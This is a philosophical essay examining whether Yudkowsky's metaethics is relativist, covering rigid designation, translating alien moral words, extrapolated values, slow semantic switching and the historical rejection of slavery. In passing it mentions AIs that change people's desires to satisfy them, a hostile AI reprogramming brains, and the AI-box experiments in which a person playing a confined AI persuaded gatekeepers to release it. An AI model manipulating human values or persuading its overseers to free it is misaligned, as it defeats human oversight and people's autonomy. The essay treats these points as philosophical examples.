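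Yudkowsky agreed that a theory would be relativist if its account of what is right referred to human beings, but he denied that his does. The critic had asked why we should do what we prefer rather than what some alien species prefers. Yudkowsky replied, without mentioning human preferences, that children shouldn't die and that they should live, be happy and have fun.

Another reader thought Yudkowsky differed from the relativists only in his choice of words. Relativists use "morality" for whatever considerations would compel a creature after full reflection, so different creatures may have different moralities. Yudkowsky uses the word only for the considerations that in fact compel human beings, so he says "morality" where relativists would say "the morality that humans have".

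A further difference concerns translation. In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious children and think they ought to. If "right" were an indexical, we could translate the aliens' word for what they ought to do as "right", just as we translate the French "je" as "I" although each speaker uses it for a different person. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a mistake, because our word is about saving babies and theirs is about eating them. If we translated their word as "babyeating" instead, the two species would agree about both what was right and what was babyeating.

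A critic asked what justifies saying that we have mistranslated the aliens rather than that they disagree with us about morality. If someone claimed that morality is about protecting freedom, and that the Spanish word "ética" really stands for honouring one's duties to one's family, it would follow that Spaniards don't disagree with us about morality but are talking about a different subject. This is absurd, because "ética" means ethics. A defender of slavery could have used the same trick to deny that he disagreed with abolitionists.

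Yudkowsky can reply that Spaniards and abolitionists share our question and the aliens don't. But translators relied on how Spaniards use "ética" when they praise, blame and decide what to do, and translated it as "ethics" without first comparing anyone's reflective values. If the aliens use their word in the same ways, a translator has good evidence that it means "right". Yudkowsky's main reason for denying that he is a relativist therefore depends on a theory of translation that few translators would follow.

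Whether the charge is fair also depends on what "relativism" means. Many people who worry about relativism worry that an act could become right because the agent, or the people around her, approve of it. Yudkowsky's account doesn't allow that. But it does allow two speakers who embody different questions to both speak truly when one says "this is right" and the other, using the same sounds, says "this is not right". Speaker relativists also hold this view, and they too can keep the speaker's attitudes out of the content of what she says.

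The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers theories of moral language with this feature. According to such a theory, we speak truly if we say that a paperclip maximizer shouldn't kill Bob, while the machine speaks truly if it says that it should. Carlsmith counts this as a way of dodging an unwelcome implication, and finds that it doesn't remove his discomfort. We can fight the machine or trade with it, but we have lost the hope of showing that it is mistaken about its basic reasons for acting. (Yudkowsky would deny that the machine is talking about what it *should* do, but he has given up the same hope.)

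Carlsmith finds some realist alternatives uncomfortable too. If what we should do is completely independent of what we care about, it might turn out that we should fill the universe with helium, even if we understood everything about doing so and still saw nothing appealing in it. On a theory that ties "should" to what we would care about if we understood everything, nobody could be cut off in this way from what they should do. Yudkowsky's theory offers similar protection to anyone whose values stay as they are, since the considerations that make an act right would move them on reflection. But a person who had taken the murder pill might feel no attraction at all to what was right.

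### Whether rigidity was the point to stress

Some critics wanted Yudkowsky's essays to concentrate on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. They complained that he seemed to treat rigid designation as more important. Another reader feared that making moral words rigid was "a kind of 'trick'", because the words would still seem to have absolute authority after losing what had justified it.

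The complaint has some force. The critics who called Yudkowsky a relativist didn't believe that a murder pill would make murder right, so he could not persuade them by showing that it wouldn't. They doubted that people's values would converge, or that we could call a creature with alien values mistaken, and rigidity has no bearing on either question. One reader with a background in metaethics thought Yudkowsky had shown that something like moral realism could be true in a purely physical universe, but found no argument that it was true, because Yudkowsky had never made a proper case that people who knew more and reasoned better would come to value the same things.

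Rigidity does matter, though, for the problem that led Yudkowsky to metaethics. An AI whose goal is to satisfy whatever desires people end up with has a motive to change those desires, while an AI whose goal is what "right" stands for now does not, provided that its designers have identified the correct computation. Another participant told Chappell that he would be content with an AI that correctly followed his values, whether or not they were right by any other criterion. That may be enough for someone who has to decide what to build. But Chappell had asked whether the values themselves might be mistaken, and if they were, an AI that followed them perfectly would act on the mistake.

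## What happens when values change over time

In the eighteenth century, many English speakers said there was nothing wrong with slavery, and hardly anyone says so now. Perhaps people discovered that slavery had been wrong all along. Or perhaps "wrong" came to stand for something else, and what those earlier speakers said was true in the language of their time.

A rigid term refers to the same property in every possible world we use it to describe, but its reference can still change from one generation of speakers to another. Rigidity therefore doesn't settle whether a change in human values would change what "right" means. We can truly say in our own language that slavery was wrong in 1750, whatever people thought of it then. But the slaveholders' word "wrong" could also have been rigid and referred to a different property, and so could the word our descendants inherit from us.

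### A question that includes how it may change

Toby Ord raised this problem in 2008, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation*. Yudkowsky had said that "should" refers to a fixed question that the speaker's mind embodies. Ord called this question Q_P for a person P and asked whether it had to be tied to a particular time. If P's preferences later changed, he asked, did P mean something different by "should" before the change, or was P mistaken at one of the two times? He also asked whether it would matter that P had changed by acquiring better information.

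Yudkowsky answered that the starting question specifies how it changes. If P's preferences change in a way the question provides for, P has made moral progress and stays within the same "frame of moral reference". He thought we share such a frame with the ancient Greeks but not with a paperclip maximizer. But if a hostile AI reprograms P's brain, it has harmed P and changed P's frame.

Ord asked how this would apply to Mary, who values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would persuade her to value everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would ever change her values. Ord wanted to know whether Mary, when she asks what she should do, is asking what maximizes her own pleasure or what maximizes total pleasure. Yudkowsky replied that her question includes both her present aim and her responsiveness to the arguments. He thought her "should" refers to the result of extrapolating that question,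 which may well be whatever maximizes total pleasure.

Suppose Mary has a box of chocolates that would give her friends more pleasure than it would give her. If she says "I should eat them all myself", she is already mistaken on Yudkowsky's account, although she couldn't tell this from her current values. Once the arguments have persuaded her, she can say that she used to be wrong without saying that she used to mean something else by "should".

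But Mary might not want to be persuaded. A reader in the 2012 discussion *[SEQ RERUN] Morality as Fixed Computation* supposed that her sensitivity to moral arguments came from a bug in her brain, and that she was otherwise content with her selfish desires. Ord had also asked whether it mattered if she strongly opposed changing her values. Yudkowsky noted that some religious fundamentalists may insist that their values must never change. He said he would at least count responsiveness to factual arguments as always valid, and added that this was his own moral judgement. The fundamentalist doesn't share that judgement, so if it helps determine what his word "should" refers to, the reference depends partly on Yudkowsky's values.

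### The chain of approving selves

Ord then described a chain of three selves. The first approves of the second, and the second approves of the third, but the first does not approve of the third. He asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?" For example, a devout young woman might approve of becoming someone who reads her scriptures critically. That critical reader might approve of becoming an atheist, but the devout woman would be appalled at the idea.

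Yudkowsky seems to have answered "That's progress", remarking that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified at parts of our civilization. Calling the change progress is plausible if the first self would stop disapproving once she had heard the arguments. "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated wishes to her present self. The distance is short if she would readily agree, medium if she would need a long education before the wishes seemed obvious, and long if she would find them incomprehensible. If the devout woman is at a medium distance from the atheist, her present horror is little evidence of which of them is right.

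The case is harder if the devout woman would still disapprove after hearing everything, because the last step depends on a standard of argument that only the critical reader accepts. This could happen, since Yudkowsky allows that arguments can change what we count as an argument. If each step has to meet only the standards held at the time by the person taking it, a long enough chain could lead from her to someone who loves cruelty. But requiring every step to meet the original standards would let people adopt better standards only when their old ones already recommend them.

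In the same exchange, Yudkowsky rejects one way of avoiding this choice, which is to define a person's extrapolated question as whatever that extrapolated question would approve of. The calculation would either never finish or allow any result. The extrapolation has to start from the person's present question and proceed in a definite order. That makes the account well defined, but it doesn't guarantee that the first self would accept the result.

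Yudkowsky admits that people who hear the same arguments in different orders might end up with different values. Mary might come to care about everyone's pleasure if she heard one argument first, and only about her family's if she heard another first. His main idea was for an AI to consider all the orders and see how far the results agreed. Where they disagreed, there might be no fact about what Mary should do, in her sense of "should".

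### Arguments and drugs

Yudkowsky's answer depends on distinguishing arguments, which can lead to moral progress, from things like drugs, which merely change people. If he defines a valid moral argument as one that improves our opinions about what is right, his account of "right" will be circular. It would help if he could define a valid argument without using moral terms.

Ord thought this was possible. He used "best" arguments to mean the most convincing ones, which is no more a moral claim than calling something the best available scientific theory. But people can find bad arguments convincing. Another reader mentioned experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI confined to a computer and persuaded two people to let it out, although both had been adamant that they would not. He used only words, but that doesn't show that the two people had learnt anything.

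Allowing only true statements of fact doesn't rule out bad ways of changing someone. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky would distrust an AI that persuaded him only by telling him new facts, presumably because it could choose which facts to tell and when. Yudkowsky agreed that he would trust some AIs to give him drugs and would not trust others to tell him the truth. So we can't separate good ways of changing someone from bad ones by whether they use arguments or drugs. He also thinks we can't appeal to what a person would think after hearing all the *relevant* arguments, because calling an argument relevant already means approving of its influence.

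Arbital counts only the kinds of argument that the person herself would endorse as valid. We could describe those without moral terms, since which influences Mary endorses is a psychological fact, and anyone writing a program to extrapolate her values would have to do something similar. But the results might differ depending on whether we used what Mary endorses now, what she would endorse on a calmer day, or what she would endorse after meeting the people her choices affect.

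Yudkowsky accepts that choosing between such specifications is a moral judgement that others can challenge. He treats the choice as one more guess we make from within our own question. This is a reasonable way to deliberate, since we have to start from the values we have. It works less well as an explanation of what Mary's word refers to, because the facts about her mind don't determine which specification to use.

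### A population that likes murder

In the same discussion, a commenter, Tom McCabe, imagined that some powerful beings had reprogrammed everyone to like murder, both as murderers and as victims. An AI that serves human values could respond by reprogramming people to hate murder again. It could also leave their minds alone and forcibly stop them from killing each other, which would greatly distress them. Or it could adopt their new values and create more people so that there could be more murders. McCabe asked whether such an AI should work out what people value once, when it first starts up, or keep revising its conclusions as people change.

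One reader wanted the AI to reprogram everybody back, freeze them indefinitely or put them in a simulation where they would only think they were murdering each other. This reader refused to take the moral arguments of murder-lovers seriously. McCabe replied that a person born in 1800 might have dismissed modern arguments against slavery in the same way. A participant granted the general point but said, "If I know anything at all about morality, then I know murder is wrong." That is hard to deny, but someone in 1800 might have been just as certain that slavery was permissible. Yudkowsky's account offers a better reason for treating the cases differently. The person from 1800 would be changing his mind because of arguments, while the murder-lovers acquired their values when somebody altered their brains.

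There is also a practical reason for the AI not to revise its standard whenever people's values change. Doing so would give it the same motive as the AI that made its programmer want iron. But an AI that preserved the moral opinions of 1800 might have preserved slavery. Arbital discusses what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had needed to instruct a superintelligent machine. They might have asked for personal virtues and glorious deaths in battle. But they could also have noticed that people sometimes change their minds, and tried to give the machine a fixed question that it could answer differently than they would.

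Keeping the old moral standard doesn't necessarily mean the AI should reverse the reprogramming. As another reader pointed out, that depends on what the old morality contains. Our own values include concern about distress and about altering people's minds without their consent. If the people who love murder had lived that way for generations, our values might favour something gentler than reprogramming them.

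McCabe also asked about a phrase in Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", which allows the procedure for extrapolating people's wishes to rewrite or even replace itself. McCabe thought this might mean that the AI would update its standard as humanity changed, and so would end up serving the murder-lovers. But "we" presumably refers to the people whose minds the AI examined at the beginning. If they would not want the AI to follow whatever values somebody forced on their descendants, it has no reason to do so.

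### Slow switching

On Yudkowsky's account, reprogramming seems to change what the murder-lovers mean by "wrong" immediately, because they no longer embody our question. An externalist can say the change takes longer. On Boyd's theory, their word "wrong", like the drugged people's, would keep its old reference until a different property came to regulate its use.

Philosophers of mind have examined such change by extending Putnam's story about Oscar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* describes a version in which government agents secretly move Oscar to Twin Earth while he is asleep. At first his word "water" still refers to the liquid on Earth. But he now drinks XYZ and talks about it with his new neighbours, and over time his word comes to refer to XYZ. Oscar doesn't notice this, and he couldn't discover it just by thinking. If "wrong" can change its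 reference in the same way, a whole society might come to use it for something other than moral wrongness without noticing.

It is hard to say when such a switch is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* describes several possibilities. Oscar's new concept may replace the old one. He may have both, so that "water" refers to one liquid when he remembers his childhood and to the other when he orders a drink. He may have a single concept that covers both liquids, or there may be no fact about which concept his word expresses. Heal (1998) notes that in the first few days Oscar might explain "water" by mentioning both the liquid in his glass and the ice he skated on last winter. She suggests that the switch takes place once samples from the new planet set the standard for what counts as "water". Goldberg (2005) thinks that what Oscar would say if told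 about the move can also matter, since he might deny that his old memories are about the new liquid.

If the murder-lovers still teach their children the word "wrong" using examples of theft and betrayal, they have kept most of the old standard cases. If they learned of the reprogramming and began to worry that they had been mistaken about murder, that would be some evidence that they were still talking about wrongness. The comparison with Oscar is imperfect, though, because his habits stay much the same when his surroundings change. The murder-lovers' attitudes change in the same surroundings, and an externalist would still have to find some new property that had come to regulate their word.

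During a switch, a word may not refer to just one thing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hartry Field's 1973 argument that "mass", as Newton's followers used it, did not determinately refer to either of two quantities that physicists later distinguished, one of which increases with a body's speed while the other does not. Newton's followers said some things that are true only of the first and others that are true only of the second. Field held that "mass" partially referred to both, so a sentence containing the word was true if it was true on both interpretations and false if it was false on both. We could treat "right" similarly by using Yudkowsky's idea of comparing the results of many extrapolations. We would call an act right if it is approved in every result and leave the other cases undecided.

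Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, tries to reconcile shifting reference with moral realism. One of Wen's examples is the claim that abortion at 150 days is permissible. Wen argues that both our use of a vague moral word and factors beyond our control may help to shift what the word refers to.

### When a revised word keeps its subject

People might still be talking about the same subject even if a word's reference changed somewhat. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing vague everyday concepts with more precise ones. P. F. Strawson objected that questions asked with the new concepts are new questions, so answering them would not answer our original ones. Cappelen (2018), in *Conceptual Engineering*, replies that people can say the same thing even when their words differ slightly in what they refer to. If two people say "Jill is smart" but have different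 standards in mind, we can still report that both said Jill is smart. Similarly, he thinks people can go on talking about families even as the meaning of "family" changes.

This makes it easier to say that we and the slaveholders are both talking about what is wrong. But it doesn't follow that the slaveholders were mistaken. Suppose a teacher at a very selective school says Jill isn't smart, and a teacher at an ordinary school says she is. Both are talking about whether Jill is smart, but if they have different standards, both may be right.

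Sawyer, in *The role of concepts in fixing language*, objects that Cappelen needs concepts to explain how a topic continues, but his framework leaves them out. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, doubt that any single test of topic continuity suits every purpose. People may care whether they can still communicate smoothly, whether a word still represents what mattered to its earlier users, or whether it still supports the same inferences. For example, someone who uses "good" to decide what to do may think a new definition changes the subject if the word no longer plays that role. Someone who mainly wants to avoid confusion may be satisfied if people can still understand each other.

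Before we call the rejection of slavery a discovery, we need to know whether a slaveholder in 1750 spoke falsely when he said that slavery was not wrong. That doesn't seem to depend on our purposes, though they may well affect whether we say that two people share a topic.

### Whether people discovered that slavery was wrong

Slaveholders condemned theft, kidnapping and cruelty, and abolitionists argued that slavery involved all three. Both sides therefore seem to have shared many standard cases of wrongdoing. We now treat slavery itself as a standard case, and would reject a moral theory that permitted it. But adding an example needn't change what a word refers to, just as finding another nugget doesn't change what "gold" refers to.

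On Sayre-McCord's account of moral kind terms, slaveholders were mistaken about slavery if, according to the best moral theory, the same kind regulated the use of "wrong" before and after abolition and slavery belongs to that kind. A defender of slavery could have accepted this account of moral terms but held a different moral theory. We would have to answer him with moral arguments, because the history of the word "wrong" alone would not show which moral theory was better.

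The English speakers who used the word "wrong" in 1750 also included many enslaved people who condemned slavery. If a word's reference depends on how the whole community uses it, their use counts as well as the slaveholders'.

A follower of Field might say that in 1750 "wrong" partially referred to two properties, harming anybody without good reason and harming a member of one's own society without good reason. Slavery was wrong in the first sense but may not have been in the second, so "slavery is wrong" would have been neither true nor false. People who rejected slavery would then have been making the word more precise. But many defenders of slavery claimed that enslaved people were inferior or were better off as they were. They would not have needed these excuses if "wrong," as they used it, had not applied to harming outsiders. This suggests that they accepted the broader standard and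 deceived themselves about how it applied.

Some accounts allow even less room for a change in meaning. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes one on which "wrong" refers to whatever property people first used it to name, provided that each later speaker intends to refer to what the previous one did. If every speaker since 1750 has had that intention, "wrong" refers to the same property now as it did then. But a word's reference can change even when speakers intend to preserve it. Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, and came to name the island because Europeans misunderstood the people they had learnt the name from.

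Collins (2011), in *Why the Debate Between Originalists and Evolutionists Rests on a Semantic Mistake*, argues that people can change how they use a word without changing its meaning. He also discusses temporal externalism, the view that what a word means at one time can depend partly on what happens later. On this view, our rejection of slavery might help to make it true that "wrong" already applied to slavery in 1750. Slaveholders who said slavery was not wrong would then have been mistaken. But, uncomfortably, if the defenders of slavery had won the argument, those slaveholders' words might have meant something else and been true.

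On Yudkowsky's account, a slaveholder was mistaken if valid arguments would have led him to reject slavery. This was probably true of many slaveholders, because many relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. War and the deaths of an older generation also helped to change public opinion, but on this account whether a slaveholder was mistaken depends only on what valid arguments would have led him to believe.

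But there may have been a slaveholder whom no fact or argument could have persuaded. On Yudkowsky's account, he was asking a different question from the abolitionists, so they misdescribed him when they called him mistaken about right and wrong. Boyd can still call him mistaken. On Boyd's theory, he had learnt the word "wrong" from a community whose use of it determined which property it referred to, and it referred to that property however little he cared about it.
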